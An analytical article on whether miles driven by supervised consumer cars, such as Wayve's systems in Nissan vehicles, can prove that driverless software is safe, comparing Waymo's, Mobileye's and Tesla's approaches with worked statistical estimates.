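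Volume production also yields evidence about reliability, which supervision obscures much less because a driver can prevent a collision but not a camera failure. At an average of 30 mph, the 50,000 cars would run for nearly 17 million hours a year, counting all their driving. A part that fails once in a million hours would fail about 17 times, often enough for engineers to find a pattern. Fifteen taxis averaging 15 mph would run for 30,000 hours a year and have such a failure about once in 33 years. The findings won't transfer perfectly to taxis, whose computers may run hot for ten hours a day and whose doors open far more often. Even so, Nissan could learn about a leaking camera housing from its customers' cars before the fault affected a driverless fleet.

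### How many miles would be enough

Software safety is much harder to establish than the reliability of a camera. About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has had no fatal crash, and its operator wants to show that its death rate is lower. For simplicity, assume each fatal crash kills one person.

If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). The operator can rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%, which happens when *rm* is about 3. The distance required is therefore

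*m* = 3 ÷ *r* = 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

Kalra and Paddock used the same method in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. With a slightly lower human rate of 1.09, they arrived at 275 million miles.

| Illustrative fleet | Miles a year on the system | Time to reach 250 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 private cars, 10,000 miles each, 40% on the system | 200 million | 15 months |
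| 15 taxis, 30,000 miles each | 450,000 | About 556 years |

The gap between the two rows is the strongest argument for consumer cars as a source of evidence. Even a system with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 250 million miles without a fatal crash. If one occurred, the operator would need about 395 million miles to reach the same conclusion. In Great Britain, the death rate is roughly 0.5 per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate, so showing that a system matches the average driver would take 600 million miles without a death.

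Operators can reach a conclusion sooner by counting injuries, minor collisions or hard braking, which are all more common than fatal crashes. But they have to assume that a system with fewer minor crashes also has fewer fatal ones. That assumption is plausible but may not hold, because a system could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in traffic and still fail to detect a person lying in a dark road.

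### Why supervised miles don't prove driverless safety

A driver would be watching for all 200 million miles in the table, and the driver can make bad software look safe. Suppose the software alone would cause ten fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and drivers prevent 95% of them. The fleet would have 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and appear more than twice as safe as American drivers. With nobody at the wheel, the same cars would be about eight times as dangerous as American drivers.

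Owners also choose when to use the system, and may switch it off in snow, in a crowded car park or at a junction where it recently frightened them. The 40% of miles driven on the system could therefore be the easiest 40%. A driverless taxi carrying a passenger has no driver to take over when the road gets difficult, although its operator can keep it out of areas or weather it can't handle.

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve updates its large models "month on month". If the carmakers released a new version every month, each would cover about 17 million miles before the next replaced it, or 7% of the distance required. Earlier miles still provide some evidence about a new version, because most of the behaviour carries over. But a new version can be worse at something the old one did well, so an operator can't add up the miles from 15 versions and treat the total as a test of the last.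 The miles also come from cars with different sensors and computers, which divides the total further.

Engineers can learn more from a takeover by simulating what would have happened without it. They recreate the scene, leave the software in control and see whether it brakes in time. If drivers took over four million times in a year and the simulation ended in a serious crash in 100 cases, Wayve would have 100 specific problems to fix and a rough estimate of the risk of removing the driver. The estimate depends on how accurately the simulation predicts other people's behavior. A cyclist who saw the car stop might have acted differently if it had kept going.

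Supervised fleets can also show how often hazards occur, which developers need to know when they choose test scenes for a safety case. And they can provide strong evidence that a system isn't ready. If a car crashes more often than human-driven cars even with someone supervising, its developer has no basis for removing that person. A good supervised record is a minimum requirement for a driverless service, and the developer needs other evidence as well.

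### The case against starting with driver assistance

Waymo tried driver assistance early and gave it up. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how, in autumn 2012, the company, then a Google project, lent Lexus cars to Google employees for their commutes. The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and turned on the self-driving feature. Cameras in the cars showed that they did not follow the company's instructions, according to Business Insider, and one fell asleep at around 55 mph. Google then concentrated on cars that need no supervision.

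A reliable system encourages people to stop watching, so better software can make the car more dangerous. In an invented example, an early version needs help every 10 miles, and an alert driver fails to give it once in 10,000 times, so a dangerous failure occurs every 100,000 miles. A later version needs help only every 1,000 miles, but its bored driver misses one case in 20, so a dangerous failure occurs every 20,000 miles, five times as often as before. Driver-monitoring cameras have improved since 2012. But Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, recalled on the podcast that Masayoshi Son, the head of Wayve's investor SoftBank, fell asleep during a demonstration drive in London. Son was a passenger, so no harm came of it. Kendall took it as a compliment to the software's smoothness, but the owner of a supervised car, who has to stay alert, will feel the same smoothness.

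John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, made a broader argument in 2021, calling it "a misconception" that a company can keep improving driver assistance until it turns into full autonomy, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla’s Autopilot Won’t Achieve Full Autonomy, Waymo CEO Says*. A supervised product earns money by being pleasant and useful most of the time, while a driverless one has to be safe in the few cases that its maker previously left to the driver. Those cases may require other sensors, backup systems and staff who can help a stranded car, and a company could keep customers happy for years without solving them.

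Robotaxis need to be far more reliable than supervised cars. A system that needs human help once in 1,000 hours would seem almost perfect to an owner who drives an hour a day, since that would be about once in three years. A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis using the same system, each running ten hours a day, would need help ten times a day.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, sets a far more demanding target. It puts the rate of deaths with human drivers at about one per million hours of driving and argues that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer, with one death per billion hours. Proving this by driving alone would take roughly 30 billion miles, or 150 years for the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. Mobileye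 instead proposes writing formal rules for safe driving and building separate sensing systems that are unlikely to fail together, so that engineers can test each one with far less data.

The thousandfold target is a judgement about public opinion, and regulators have asked for much less. Britain's draft principles refer to a careful and competent human driver. Mobileye also sells driver assistance while it develops driverless cars, so it evidently doesn't regard driver assistance as a dead end. Its calculation is an argument against relying on accumulated miles as proof of safety, including for Waymo.

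Waymo nevertheless has by far the best direct evidence. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Nobody was in the driver's seat to prevent a crash, so this evidence doesn't have the main weakness of supervised miles. However, Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and the result applies to the places and conditions in which its cars drive. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because at the average American rate human drivers would have about three in that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

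The same Fortune report describes a failure that more mileage had not prevented. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Roadworks had also stopped Wayve's Mach-E in Detroit, but its operator could exchange gestures with the worker and drive on.

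Waymo attributes its results partly to using several types of sensor, which most private cars lack. It calls them indispensable in the first lesson of *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo drove those miles with its own fleet, without selling any supervised cars to the public. A developer can therefore reach driverless operation without customers' data if it can pay for the cars, the maps and the years of testing.

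### Wayve's reply and Tesla's experience

Kendall's reply is mainly about cost and reach. He told Sequoia Capital that companies that started in Phoenix with extensive infrastructure and expensive hardware would have "limited runway". Claims Journal reported that Waymo's service covers about a dozen cities after more than a decade of development. If Wayve's software works on mass-produced cars without detailed maps, it could reach many more places at a lower price per vehicle. Licence fees could also support the company until it can remove the driver.

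In the same interview, he said that Wayve can't keep adding data and hope the errors disappear, and that it needs an architecture that can support a proper safety case. He also told Arm that evaluating these systems and proving their safety is one of the harder problems. His position is closer to Mobileye's and Waymo's than his company's talk of fleet learning suggests. He also partly agrees with Waymo on sensors. He thinks cameras alone can reach human-level driving, but he wants to add radar and lidar to exceed that level and to provide redundancy in driverless cars.

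This partly answers Krafcik's objection. Wayve is developing the Leaf with separate hardware, so it doesn't expect to turn an Elgrand into a taxi with one update. It also doesn't have to wait for customers' cars, because it can give the London taxis trained drivers, record every takeover, simulate the consequences, and then remove the drivers from a few cars on a limited set of roads. That is closer to Waymo's route, with the consumer cars as a supplement. Kendall's reply is weaker on proof, because cheap hardware and wide coverage don't establish how safe the software is without a driver. Wayve has also published far less about its failures than about where its cars have driven.

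Tesla has followed the consumer route for longer than anyone. It first gave selected American customers supervised city driving in October 2020, and its customers have since driven billions of miles with it. By September 2026 Tesla was also running driverless Cybercabs in Austin, which shows that a company can develop software in customers' cars and later use it without a driver, at least on a small scale. Tesla already has the huge volume of recordings that Wayve hopes to get from its partners.

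But Tesla took nearly six years to get that far. Even with billions of supervised miles, far more than the 250 million in the calculation above, it still had to launch gradually and find out how its taxis performed. It opened its Austin service in June 2025 in a limited area, with safety monitors in the cars. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the monitors would be gone within a few months. In December he promised to remove them within three weeks, but they were still on board on 20 January 2026, according to Electrek (2026), which also reported that the cars had a high crash rate even with monitors.

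Electrek reports that Krafcik blames Tesla's sensors. He argues that without lidar to measure distance or radar to measure speed, Tesla's system struggles in blinding sun, heavy rain and low-contrast scenes. If he is right, Tesla's slow progress is due more to relying on cameras than to starting with supervised cars. Critics of the consumer route could reply that the sensor choice was part of that route, because Tesla had to keep down the price of millions of private cars. Wayve's Leaf will be a better test of the two explanations, because it comes from a company that sells driver assistance to carmakers but has both radar and lidar. If it also took years to drive without supervision, missing sensors would be a much weaker explanation.
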